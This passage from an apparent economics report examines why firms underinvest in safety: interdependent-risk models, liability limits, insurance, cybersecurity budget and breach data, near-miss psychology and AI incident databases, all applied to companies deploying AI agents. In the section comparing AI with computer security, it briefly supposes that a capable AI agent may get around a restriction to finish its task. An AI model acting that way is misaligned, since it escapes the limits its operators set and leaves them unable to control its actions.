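| **This airline does not screen** | $200 | $280 |

If the other airline screens, screening saves a net $15. If it doesn't, screening costs $5 more than it saves, because the plane may be lost to a transferred bag anyway. There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which either both airlines screen or neither does. Each airline is $95 better off when both screen, but neither will start screening alone.

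The wholesaler with a payment agent could face the same problem. It can supervise its own agent closely and still pay false invoices that a supplier's compromised agent sends through a trusted channel. The wholesaler therefore gains less from its own safety spending when its suppliers spend less on theirs.

This effect is much stronger in computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and one unprotected neighbour, protection is worth buying if it costs less than $180. With ten unprotected neighbours, the limit falls to about $70, and with fifty to about $1. In this model, a well-informed firm surrounded by unprotected ones may spend almost nothing on protection, even when it would bear the losses itself.

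The remedy depends on the cost of screening. At $185, each airline will screen if it is confident that the other will, so a rule from an industry association may be enough. At $220, an airline would rather not screen even if the other does, although both would be better off if both did, so they need a rule with penalties or a subsidy. Making firms liable for the losses they cause to others would also help in principle, but it requires finding out who caused them. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the bag that carried the bomb. Tracing a loss through several companies' AI agents could be similarly difficult.

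In the basic model, firms are identical, so they all make the same choice. In reality, protection costs some firms less than others, so one firm may invest while another doesn't. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms whose costs differ.

Other firms' precautions can reduce a firm's incentive to take its own. The more people get vaccinated, for example, the less each remaining person gains from vaccination. Anderson and Moore describe a similar problem when security depends on everyone's combined effort, as it does in testing software for flaws. The party that gains the most from each dollar of effort does the work, and the rest benefit without contributing. Companies that use the same AI model may leave the testing to one another for this reason.

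### When buyers cannot judge safety

A customer who bears the whole loss may be willing to pay for a safer product but unable to recognise one. Anderson and Moore explain the problem with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Fifty good cars worth $2,000 each and fifty bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car would sell at that price, so only the bad cars stay on the market and the price drops to about $1,000.

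Software buyers are in a similar position. A vendor can claim that its product is secure, but customers have no reason to believe it, so they won't pay extra. Often the vendor doesn't know how secure the product is either. According to Moore and Anderson, vendors therefore spend their money on marketing rather than engineering.

If deployers can't judge the safety of AI systems, developers lose one of their main commercial reasons to invest in it. Safer providers can charge higher fees, as in Tsoy's model, only if deployers can tell whose systems cause fewer accidents. A deployer can count the wrong answers in a trial, but is much less likely to see a rare failure, such as an agent sending a large payment to a fraudster once in a million transactions. The market may therefore give developers little reward for preventing rare failures, even if it rewards them for reducing common errors.

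Credible independent testing can separate this explanation from the one based on externalities. If buyers can't judge quality, testing should raise the price of safer products even if the law on who pays for accidents stays the same, but better information won't make buyers pay more if they don't bear the losses. The tests have to be hard to cheat, though. Moore and Anderson report that companies repeatedly gamed the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for secure products.

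Vendors also have a reason to delay security regardless of what buyers know. According to Anderson and Moore, when a company is trying to make its platform dominant, as Microsoft was with Windows, strict security makes work harder for the outside developers whose products it needs. Races between AI developers may create a similar pressure.

### Unknown probabilities and repeated decisions

Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm knows the probability of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the size of the loss. They acknowledge that there is no simple way to determine these. With a new AI system, a firm may not even know which failures are possible.

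Moore and Anderson describe a model by Böhme and Moore in which a firm faces several possible attacks and doesn't know which would be easiest for the attacker. If the firm can invest only once, moderate uncertainty leads it to protect more of its assets, while severe uncertainty leads it to protect none. If it can invest repeatedly, it may do best to protect little at first, wait for an attack and then fix the weakness. Moore and Anderson conclude that uncertainty can explain underinvestment as well as externalities can. If they are right, a jump in spending after an incident may be part of a sensible plan, even though it looks like a reaction to a surprise.

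Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so the firm decides only once and can't learn from experience or gain anything by acting early. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in clusters over time. A company that waits before protecting its AI systems may learn which safeguards it needs, but adding them late costs more.

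Waiting makes sense only if the firm can survive the first failure. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses, partly because they assume the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. They note that a risk-averse firm would spend more on security. Such a firm should be especially careful about failures that could ruin it, but the law weakens that incentive by limiting how much a ruined firm has to pay.

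### Losses larger than the firm can pay

A company can't pay more than it owns, and limited liability generally protects its shareholders from having to pay the rest. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything. In the larger accident, the victims bear the remaining $70,000, which is an externality even if the law makes the person who caused the accident fully liable.

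If the firm in the worked example is liable for the whole $40 million but has only $10 million to lose, apart from its safety budget, it spends $1.24 million, the same as if it were liable for only $10 million. The socially best budget rises to about $13 million if the potential loss is $400 million, and to about $44 million if it is $4 billion, but the firm still spends $1.24 million. Once the loss exceeds what the firm can pay, the elasticity of its spending with respect to the loss is zero. A firm with less than $2 million to lose spends nothing.

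This matters for AI because a system can become more dangerous without its owner becoming richer. If a small company gives a more capable agent wider access, the harm the agent could do to others may increase many times over, while the most the company can lose stays the same. Shavell also found that such firms take on risky activities too readily. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. However, assets here should include expected future profits, so a young company with little in the bank may still have a lot to lose and therefore a reason to be careful.

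A firm's safety spending also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts require the socially best spending of $3.47 million for the $40 million risk. A firm with $10 million to lose can spend $3.47 million and owe nothing if an accident happens. If it ignores the standard, its cheapest option is to spend $1.24 million and accept an expected loss of $2.24 million, which comes to about the same total. A firm with more than $10 million to lose therefore does better to meet the standard, even if it couldn't pay for a $40 million accident. This depends on courts knowing what adequate care is and being able to check whether a firm took it, which is difficult while AI safety methods are still changing.

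Firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause also have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell (2005) examined minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as remedies. Compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, the insured firm has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

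*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could do most to improve safety where an accident would be catastrophic and would harm people other than the firm's customers. Firms already have more reason to take care over smaller risks and faulty products, because they can lose business. Insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks, so Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends that governments require the major AI developers to insure against them.

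## What four decades of computer security say about when firms pay

Companies have bought protection for their computers since the 1980s, when the first commercial antivirus programs appeared. Computer security is therefore the best-documented case of firms paying to protect a technology they have already adopted. It also includes cases where theory predicts that firms will spend too little, such as thefts of personal data, where much of the harm falls on customers. However, the budget data cover a much shorter period, because the main European and American series both begin in 2020.

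### Security's share of the technology budget

Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025), in *NIS Investments 2025*, surveyed 1,080 organisations for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. All of them work in sectors that EU law treats as highly critical, such as energy and banking, and 83% are large. They spent 9% of their IT budgets on security in 2024. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* reported the same share for 2023, up from about 7% in 2022. The median security budget rose from €0.7 million in 2023 to €1.5 million in 2024, but the earlier survey also included sectors new to EU cybersecurity law, so some of the increase may come from the change in respondents.

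The main American series comes from surveys of chief information security officers (CISOs) by the research firm IANS and Artico Search. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) covers 587 CISOs.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security as % of IT spending | 8.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Security as % of revenue | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
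| Average growth of security budget (%) | – | 16 | 17 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Between 2020 and 2024, security spending grew faster than IT spending. Security budgets grew by about 55% in total and their share of IT spending rose by more than a third, which implies that IT spending grew by only about 3% a year. This fits IANS's account of the period. In 2025, security budgets grew by 4% while their share of IT spending fell by a percentage point, which implies that IT spending grew by 13% or 14%. The elasticity of security spending with respect to IT spending was well above 1 in the earlier years but only about 0.3 in 2025. IANS attributes the reversal to a rebound in IT spending driven by AI and cloud infrastructure.

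Changes over a single year are less reliable because the set of respondents changes. In 2023, security budgets grew by 6%, but their share of revenue rose from 0.48% to 0.63%. If both figures described the same companies, those companies' revenue would have fallen by nearly a fifth. Asking respondents about their own companies avoids this problem. In 2025, 47% of CISOs reported that revenue had grown faster than the security budget, while 21% reported the opposite.

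Growth stayed slow in 2026. The average budget rose by 5%, but the median did not grow, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*. The average is higher because a minority of companies, often with venture-capital or private-equity owners, increased their budgets substantially.

Larger companies spend more on security but a smaller share of their revenue. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports budgets ranging from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. Between the edges of those two bands, revenue rises a hundredfold and security spending thirtyfold, an elasticity of about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb's model predicts this pattern when potential losses are large and grow in proportion to revenue. But the explanation may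 instead be that large companies get more protection per dollar, since one monitoring team can watch many computers.

Estimates of normal security spending also depend on which companies answer the survey. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a 2026 benchmark from RH-ISAC, a group through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats. Its members spent 5.8% of their IT budgets on security, about half the share in the IANS survey, but 0.75% of their revenue, slightly above the IANS figure. These figures are inconsistent, because the same companies reported spending 3.9% of revenue on IT, which would put security at nearly a fifth of their IT budgets. Different respondents probably answered each question, so such benchmarks are a weak basis for deciding how much a company should spend.

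The organisations behind these surveys have different interests. ENISA is a public body that supports EU cybersecurity policy, so it has a reason to find that the policy works. IANS sells research and advice to CISOs and encourages them to use its benchmarks to argue for larger budgets. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* describes Artico as an executive search firm, and a recruiter benefits when companies hire more senior staff. BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on security, found that over 80% of about 300 security leaders were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027. In the IANS survey for 2026, 45% reported an increase. BCG surveyed leaders worldwide and included planned increases, which may explain part of the difference.

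### What makes security budgets grow

Regulatory compliance was the most common reason for investing in security among the European organisations that ENISA surveyed, with 70% naming it as a main driver (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document*, 2025). The questionnaire let respondents choose up to three drivers, so the figure isn't the share of security spending that went on compliance. The survey covered organisations in the sectors that the law regulates most strictly, and a smaller share of ordinary firms would probably name compliance.

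Spending to comply with rules may still improve protection. When asked what their investment had achieved, 45% of organisations mentioned better compliance, 41% better risk management and 35% faster or more accurate detection of incidents. In banking, which has had strict rules for longer, compliance no longer stands out among the reasons for spending. Philippou and colleagues suggest that banks have absorbed the rules into their daily work.

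American CISOs gave different reasons. Of those whose budgets were growing in 2026, 48% cited increased business or operational risk, and only 3% cited a major breach in their industry. Of those whose budgets were shrinking, 78% cited company-wide cost-cutting. Budgets grew by an average of 14% at companies with venture-capital backing and by 1% at government bodies and nonprofits. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, quotes IANS's conclusion that ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth.

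In the simplest models, the best security budget depends on possible losses and how much protection the spending buys, not on how well the company did that year. In practice, a company short of cash may cut its security budget even though attackers are just as interested in it. But a growing company may also spend more partly because it has more to protect, so the figures on ownership don't prove that available cash is the cause.

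The UK government's panel survey asks medium and large businesses how much different outside groups influence their actions on security. The table shows the share that answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT or security consultants | 47% | 53% | 53% | 64% | 60% |
| Insurers | 26% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 43% |
| Customers | 21% | 27% | 21% | 35% | 36% |
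| Regulators | 21% | 23% | 21% | 33% | 36% |
| Auditors | 19% | 22% | 21% | 29% | 30% |

Insurers' influence rose most, but every group's rose by at least 11 percentage points over the four years. Much of the increase came in 2024, when all five figures rose by 8 to 14 points. A new law or stricter insurers could hardly have raised all five at once. Businesses may have become more attentive to security in general, or the new questions about behaviour change that the UK government added to the survey that year may have affected the answers.

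Pressure from customers to spend on security comes mainly from large buyers. In ENISA's survey, 63% of organisations required suppliers to meet security standards and maintain certifications. According to DSIT, only 15% of all British businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses. A small firm that sells to a bank may therefore have to pay for security that a similar firm selling to small shops can go without.

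### Whether firms improve their controls after an incident

The British panel can show how an organisation's controls change after an incident. The UK government grouped about 1,250 organisations by the incidents they reported at their first interview, excluding phishing. There were 287 with no incident, 485 with one that had no consequences and 475 with one that caused some disruption, loss or extra work. The government then checked whether their security practices had changed by the second interview.

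The most useful measure is whether an organisation has all five controls in Cyber Essentials, a basic British security standard. The controls are prompt software updates, malware protection, firewalls, limits on administrator rights and security settings on the organisation's own devices. Across the panel, 42% of organisations gained the full set and 23% lost it, a ratio of gains to losses of 1.8. The table shows this ratio alongside those for other practices.

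| Practice | No earlier incident | Incident without consequences | Incident with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five Cyber Essentials controls | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Tools for security monitoring | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Risk assessment that covers cyber security | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Formal assessment of suppliers' risks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Adherence to at least one security standard | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

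These ratios can't prove the UK government's conclusion that many organisations react to incidents instead of preparing for them, though it is plausible. The gains appear to be a percentage of organisations that lacked a practice, and the losses a percentage of those that had it. For example, 37% of organisations stopped investing in threat intelligence, but only about 36% of businesses were investing in it in 2024. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how common a practice was to begin with.

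Suppose 71 of 100 firms have all five controls. Over a year, ten of them let a control lapse and ten of the other 29 complete the set. Coverage is still 71%, but 34% of the firms without the set gained it and only 14% of those with it lost it, a ratio of about 2.4. If 52 of the 100 firms had the set instead, equal gains and losses would give a ratio of about 1.1. The British results could therefore arise even if incidents changed nothing, provided that firms with harmful incidents already had more controls. That could easily be true, because large businesses suffer more incidents and tend to have more controls. The UK government could resolve the question by publishing each group's coverage at both interviews.

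Organisations took up security standards at much the same rate whether or not they had suffered an incident, which suggests that they seek certificates for other reasons, perhaps because customers or regulators ask for them. Even organisations that had suffered a harmful incident let supplier assessments lapse at a higher rate than they adopted them.

Some firms do react to a breach or attack, though often cheaply. In DSIT's latest survey, 61% of businesses that had identified one took action to prevent another. The most common response, from 31%, was a change involving staff or training. One business in the panel's follow-up interviews said a ransomware incident had changed its board's attitude and led to more investment.

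Incidents at other companies have a less certain effect on spending. In the British panel, 51% of businesses said reports of incidents in their own sector had helped improve their security, up from 41% a year earlier. Improving security doesn't always require a bigger budget, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the 3% of American CISOs who attributed budget growth to a breach in their industry. Some British interviewees used news of attacks on large retailers to argue for funding, while others checked their systems and decided they were secure enough.

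Security may also be worth more if a firm buys it before a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, followed more than 2,000 American healthcare organisations. They compared security investments made before a breach with those made afterwards by modelling how long each organisation went without a security failure. Early investments were associated with lower failure rates and were more cost-effective, but they had less effect when an outside requirement had prompted them. The organisations that invested early by choice may have been better managed, so timing may not account for the whole difference.

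### What a breach costs the firm itself

Most breaches that British businesses know about cost them little. In DSIT's 2025/2026 survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year. The median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and three quarters of these businesses put the cost at £200 or less. The 95th percentile was £4,000 overall and £10,000 for medium and large businesses.

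In a year, therefore, about 2% of all businesses had a breach that cost them £4,000 or more. For a business facing a 2% chance of losing exactly £4,000, removing the risk is worth about £80 a year. The real figure is higher because some losses are much larger, and DSIT warns that the survey can't measure rare, very costly incidents reliably. The survey also records only what the business believes it lost. If a criminal later uses data exposed in a breach to defraud customers, the business may never hear about it.

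Larger incidents in the United States show a similar pattern. *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) analysed more than 12,000 events, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing. The typical event cost the firm less than $200,000, about 0.4% of its annual revenue and about as much as it spent on IT security in a year. Romanosky concluded that this modest cost gives firms little incentive to spend more on security.

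The comparison with security budgets doesn't show what would happen if firms spent less. These firms already had some protection, and without it they might have had more or worse incidents. The data also cover only incidents that became known, and include costs for only a minority of those. The typical cost is far below the average because a few very large breaches account for much of the total.

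Share prices reflect costs that accounts may miss, such as the loss of customers that investors expect. Researchers compare a company's share return around the announcement of a breach with the return they would expect given the market's movement. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. *The economic cost of publicly announced information security breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) found a significant fall only when attackers had reached confidential data.

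In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that attacks exposing customers' financial information reduced companies' market value by far more than the attacks' direct cost. For a large company, even a 1% fall in value can be many times the direct cost of a breach. After these attacks, boards cut chief executives' bonuses and gave more attention to managing risk. This is some of the best evidence that firms respond to their own losses, but it covers publicly traded companies, and the owners of a small private firm have no share price in which to see such a loss.

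### Whether disclosure laws and insurance raise spending

Laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked should make firms bear more of the loss, because customers can then complain, leave or sue. California's law took effect in 2003 and other American states followed at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without such laws. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. This doesn't show that firms spent more on security, because people who learn of a leak can also protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card.

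Murciano-Goroff (2019) tested the effect on firms more directly in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* The study used the age of the software on companies' web servers to gauge how well they maintained their systems, and found the laws made at most a modest difference. Updating a web server is only a small part of security, so firms may have improved in ways the study did not measure.

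A law can also direct money to the measures it names and away from others. Many states exempted companies from notifying people about lost data if it was encrypted, which gave hospitals a reason to buy encryption software. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the loss of patient data*, found that hospitals with the software had no fewer publicised data losses overall, and had more through staff fraud and missing equipment. One explanation is that hospitals relied on encryption and became less careful about who could open the data, though encryption doesn't stop a thief who has a password.

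A similar problem arises when an organisation buys security mainly to satisfy outsiders. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, combined data on more than 5,000 American hospitals with records of 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Their statistical model separated hospitals likely to put security into practice from those likely to adopt it for show. The second group tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and to belong to smaller health systems. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and it was less effective in the hospitals that adopted it for show. The researchers inferred which hospitals these were from their characteristics and breach records, and did not observe how staff used the technology. The smaller hospitals might instead have got less from the same software because they had nobody to run it properly.

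Insurance could strengthen firms' incentives to improve security if insurers charged careless firms more. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 American policies, together with the questionnaires and formulas insurers used to set prices. Many insurers charged a flat rate, and others adjusted it for the customer's revenue or industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas included specific security measures. A firm that paid a flat rate therefore saved nothing on its premium by improving its security, as Shavell had warned.

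Insurers may have become stricter since then. In the British panel, 41% of businesses reported in 2025 that updated requirements from insurers had helped improve their security, up from 33% a year earlier. The share with a specific cyber policy rose from 18% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. Some of this rise may reflect better knowledge, because the share that didn't know whether they had cover fell from 34% to 13%. Neither figure compares security spending at insured firms with spending at similar uninsured firms, and firms that take security seriously may be more likely to buy both insurance and security.

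### Do firms spend too little on security?

The main evidence that firms spend about what their own losses justify is that most incidents cost the affected firm little. Even a publicised breach usually takes only a small percentage off a company's market value. Among British businesses in the panel, 32% described their security budget as sufficient for all their needs, 56% as sufficient for their main priorities, and only 7% as insufficient. Security spending was easier to justify than other spending for 29% of businesses and harder for 22%.

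American CISOs are much less satisfied. In IANS's 2025 survey, 11% considered their organisation adequately staffed for security. CISOs know their organisation's weaknesses well, but managers in almost any department would like more staff. A CISO may also be blamed for a breach but get little credit for saving money, and so may want more security than is best for the company.

The argument that firms spend too little on security is that they neglect basic precautions and that others bear some of the losses. In ENISA's 2025 survey, 63% of organisations took a month or longer to fix critical flaws in critical systems, and 30% had not tested or assessed their security in the past year. In its 2022 survey, 56% had taken more than a month to fix flaws. Larger security budgets have therefore not brought faster repairs, although the two samples differ. Delay can be rational when an update might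 stop a hospital's equipment or a factory's machines, but patients and customers may bear much of the loss if an attacker exploits the flaw before it is fixed.

Companies that manage IT for others are a better test of the externality explanation, because a weakness in one of them can expose many clients. In the survey, 43% of these companies had not tested their security in the past year, compared with 30% of all organisations, and 45% took more than three months to fix critical flaws, compared with 28% overall. This fits the explanation, though these companies may also have been smaller than average. Banking was the only sector that felt adequately prepared for attacks through suppliers. Philippou and colleagues connect this to stricter rules on banks' suppliers. It is also consistent with regulation having made banks take wider losses into account.

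The two cases are compatible. On balance, the evidence suggests that firms spend close to the amount on security that is best for them, but less than would be best for society. Boards respond when a breach hurts shareholders, and European organisations spend on compliance when the law requires it. But there is stronger evidence that legal pressure changes what firms buy than that it improves protection.

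### Where the comparison with AI fails

Losses in computer security usually involve an attacker. Attackers look for a new method when firms block an old one, so protection can lose value even if the firm changes nothing. An AI system can cause harm without an attacker, for example by misreading an invoice and paying the wrong supplier. Some of these faults may be cheaper to control, because ordinary errors don't adapt when a firm adds a check. But the system is already inside the company and has permission to act, so a firewall won't stop it from making a bad payment. A more capable agent may also find a way around a restriction to complete its task, much like an attacker with legitimate access.

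Security products are also more mature than AI safety products. In DSIT's survey, 81% of British businesses had up-to-date malware protection, which a firm can buy without knowing much about how it works. The survey also found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had security practices for managing AI risks. Some of those businesses had no AI to protect yet, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, a firm that wants to limit what an AI agent can do often has to design the controls itself, so its spending depends more on having skilled staff than it would for antivirus software.

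Recent security budgets can give a misleading impression of how much firms spend on AI safety. In IANS's 2026 survey, 69% of CISOs named AI as a priority for new security money, but AI in a security budget can mean software that detects attacks faster, which protects the company from outsiders without making its own AI systems safer. Holmes's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that large companies plan to spend much more on monitoring how employees use AI and on AI models that find software flaws. Only the monitoring is clearly an investment in making the company's own use of AI safer.

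The record also contains almost no information about catastrophic losses. The surveys cover only firms that survived, and studies of share prices cover breaches that investors could treat as a limited cost. Firms could learn from small incidents because most breaches do little damage to the firm itself. The security data do not show whether firms would spend more in advance if the first serious failure of an AI system could ruin them or harm thousands of people.

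## Risks that stay invisible, and what incident databases can reveal

Many managers who set an AI safety budget have never seen a serious AI failure at their own company. They have to judge the danger from years without one, which is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### How little a quiet record proves

If the wholesaler's payment agent works for three years without a serious accident, the company still can't rule out an annual risk of one as high as 63%. At that risk, the chance of three clean years in a row would be about 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and statisticians usually reject a value only if it would make the observed record less likely than that.

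| Years without an accident | Highest annual risk that fits the record (95% bound) | Chance of such a record if the true risk is 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 43% |
| 30 | 10% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | almost zero |

The last column uses 8%, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident in the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey. If all firms are equally exposed, 78% of them will have no incident in three years. A manager at one of these firms who looks only at the firm's own losses will put the risk at zero. A manager whose firm had an incident in one of the three years will put the risk at 33% a year, about four times the true figure. If firms budget from their own experience, most will spend too little and a minority too much, and spending will jump after an incident even though the danger hasn't changed.

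Quiet years are still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the wholesaler starts out thinking that the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20% a year, an average of 11%. After three quiet years, it should lower the chance of the higher figure from 50% to 35%, which brings the average down to about 8%. That might justify reducing the supervision but not ending it. Even this adjustment assumes that the agent stays the same, so it no longer holds if the company raises the payment limit from $500 to $50,000 or switches to a new model.

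The agent's individual payments provide more evidence. After 3,000 correct payments, the wholesaler can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 go wrong. To be as confident that fewer than one in a million go wrong, it would need about 3 million correct payments, which would take 60 years at 50,000 payments a year. A firm therefore learns about common mistakes quickly from experience, but learns very little about rare, expensive ones.

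Firms can learn faster by combining their records. A hundred similar firms with three clean years each have 300 years of combined experience, which lowers the bound from 63% to 1%. This works only if their systems fail independently. If all hundred use the same model, one flaw could hit them in the same week, and their combined record is much weaker evidence.

### When luck looks like safety

Managers could also learn from near misses. Suppose the agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster, but the fraudster's bank returns the money because it had frozen the account that morning for an unrelated reason. The record of losses will show another clean year, but a manager who also counts near misses will learn that a fraudster can fool the agent.

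In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people learn from near misses, events in which chance helped avert a failure. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and only a failure changed the ratings significantly. An organisation that judges managers this way gives them little reason to fix a problem that luck has hidden.

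In another experiment, students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told all the students the possible payoffs and showed them data on failures, but gave only some of them a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it tended to make riskier choices because they felt safer.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt less at risk after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. People may not, then, have felt safer because they reasonably took survival as evidence that the system was robust, an explanation the researchers considered. If managers react the same way, better accident statistics may not be enough to change what they do. However, the experiments tested individual decisions, and a company's safety budget usually needs several people's approval.

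*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), highlights later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people underestimate future danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In the wholesaler's case, "the payment came back" and "we almost lost $40,000" describe the same event, but the first is more likely to make the company complacent.

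Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, links the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something happens. According to the theory he tests, people are more prone to it when they concentrate on the details of one case. A manager who studies how the bank caught this payment may forget to ask how often banks catch such payments.

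A study co-authored by the business professor Peter Madsen, and described in the engineering magazine Design World, found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised a project's significance. A company that presents AI mainly as a way to save time may therefore overlook some near misses involving its own systems.

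### What voters reward before and after a disaster

Governments also have to decide how much to spend before anything goes wrong. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county-level data on natural disaster damage, federal disaster spending and votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national changes between elections.

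Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range for the total, roughly $3 to $27, so the exact return is unclear, but preparedness was probably well worth its cost. The next project might return less than the average, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

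Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, while preparedness spending had no significant effect. A president who wants votes therefore has more reason to fund relief after a disaster than preparedness before it, even though the same voters bear much of the damage.

The study gives only weak support for the idea that voters ignore preparedness because they can't see it. If visibility were the main problem, voters should have rewarded the largest projects, and Healy and Malhotra found no sign that they did. Voters also gave no credit for relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, which is hard to miss. They rewarded only payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. A preference for direct payments fits these results better than a failure to notice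 other spending, but Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, so they could not test visibility fully.

Their data also give little sign that a visible disaster leads to more protection. Relief rose with disaster damage, but preparedness spending did not respond significantly. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, may be an exception. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, as did 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from most of the work. In New Orleans itself, however, concern probably faded. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of voters ranked flood protection as the top concern. The later question was narrower, so the two figures exaggerate the decline.

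A more recent study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), examined how voters' experience of disasters and knowledge of policy affect their support for preparedness. The researchers found that voters opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information or were misinformed about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience of disasters. If the same is true of managers, showing them what a safeguard would save could do more than waiting for an accident.

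### How incident databases produce a count

An incident database lets a firm learn from failures elsewhere. Stanford HAI uses two, which collect cases in very different ways. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from academics, investigative journalists and others. Human editors check whether AI was sufficiently involved and whether it caused harm or nearly did. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, 55% more than in 2024.

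The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to collect AI incidents from news in several languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average rate, it would count about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database counted in 2025. Much of the difference must come from their methods, so neither total can be used to estimate how many AI failures occur.

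A case enters the count only if someone uses an AI system, the system causes harm, somebody notices the harm and connects it with AI, a journalist or researcher reports it, and an editor or a program picks up the report. A change at any of these steps changes the total. If AI use grew by 20% in a year and the press became 29% more likely to report each case, the count would rise by 55% even if the harm per use stayed the same.

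Both databases depend heavily on published reports, so press attention affects their counts. A reporter who would once have called a wrongly rejected loan a computer error may now call it an AI failure. The sharp rise in both counts is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database covers high-visibility incidents and those reported in English-language media better than others, and that manual checking slows new additions. Editors keep adding cases from earlier years, so the 2025 total may still grow. An automated monitor can process more reports in more languages, but it may count one event twice if it fails to link two articles about it.

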